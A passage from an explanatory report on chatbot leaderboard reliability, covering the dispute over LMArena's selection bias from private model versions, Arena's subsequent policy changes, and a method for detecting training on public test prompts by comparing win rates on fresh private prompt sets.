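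The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the gain from choosing the best of many versions, but gives it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. LMArena estimated the selection bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the bias shrinks as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead predicts a win rate below 52%. LMArena's estimate is more plausible for the effect of luck alone, but the simulation also counts real differences between the versions.

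LMArena also denied that it favoured large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It has since changed several rules:

- In July 2025 it began to limit how often very common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes.
- In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for models tested before release, which stays until enough new votes have arrived.
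- A developer that wants a score for a model before its public release must now confirm in writing that the released model will be identical.

The last rule, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 problem. If the released model differs from the one Arena tested, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. The policy also requires developers to keep a listed model available for at least 30 days.

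But Arena did not adopt the two main proposals in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which were to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. It also still gives developers conversations from private tests. The new votes remove the luck from a published score, but not the advantage of having tuned the model to Arena's visitors.

### Testing on fresh prompts

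A model trained towards a test usually does better on familiar prompts than on new ones, as happened with IFEval's constraints. To check for this, a team can build a private set from recent requests, using the public suite's selection procedure, and have the same judge compare models A and B on both sets. If A wins 57% on the public prompts and 50% on the private ones, A's developer may have trained on the public prompts or on similar data. But with 500 prompts in each set, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 points, so a 7-point drop is only just statistically significant.

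The new prompts may also suit B better. To check this, the team can run the same comparison on pairs of older models whose training ended before the public suite appeared. If their win rates also change between the two sets of prompts, the sets differ in some way unrelated to training.

A small gap does not rule out a problem with A either, because the private prompts may come from the same kind of users as the training data. A model tuned to Arena's visitors should also do well on new prompts from Arena. To support a claim about other people's preferences, the private set has to come from those people, and some of them should judge the responses.
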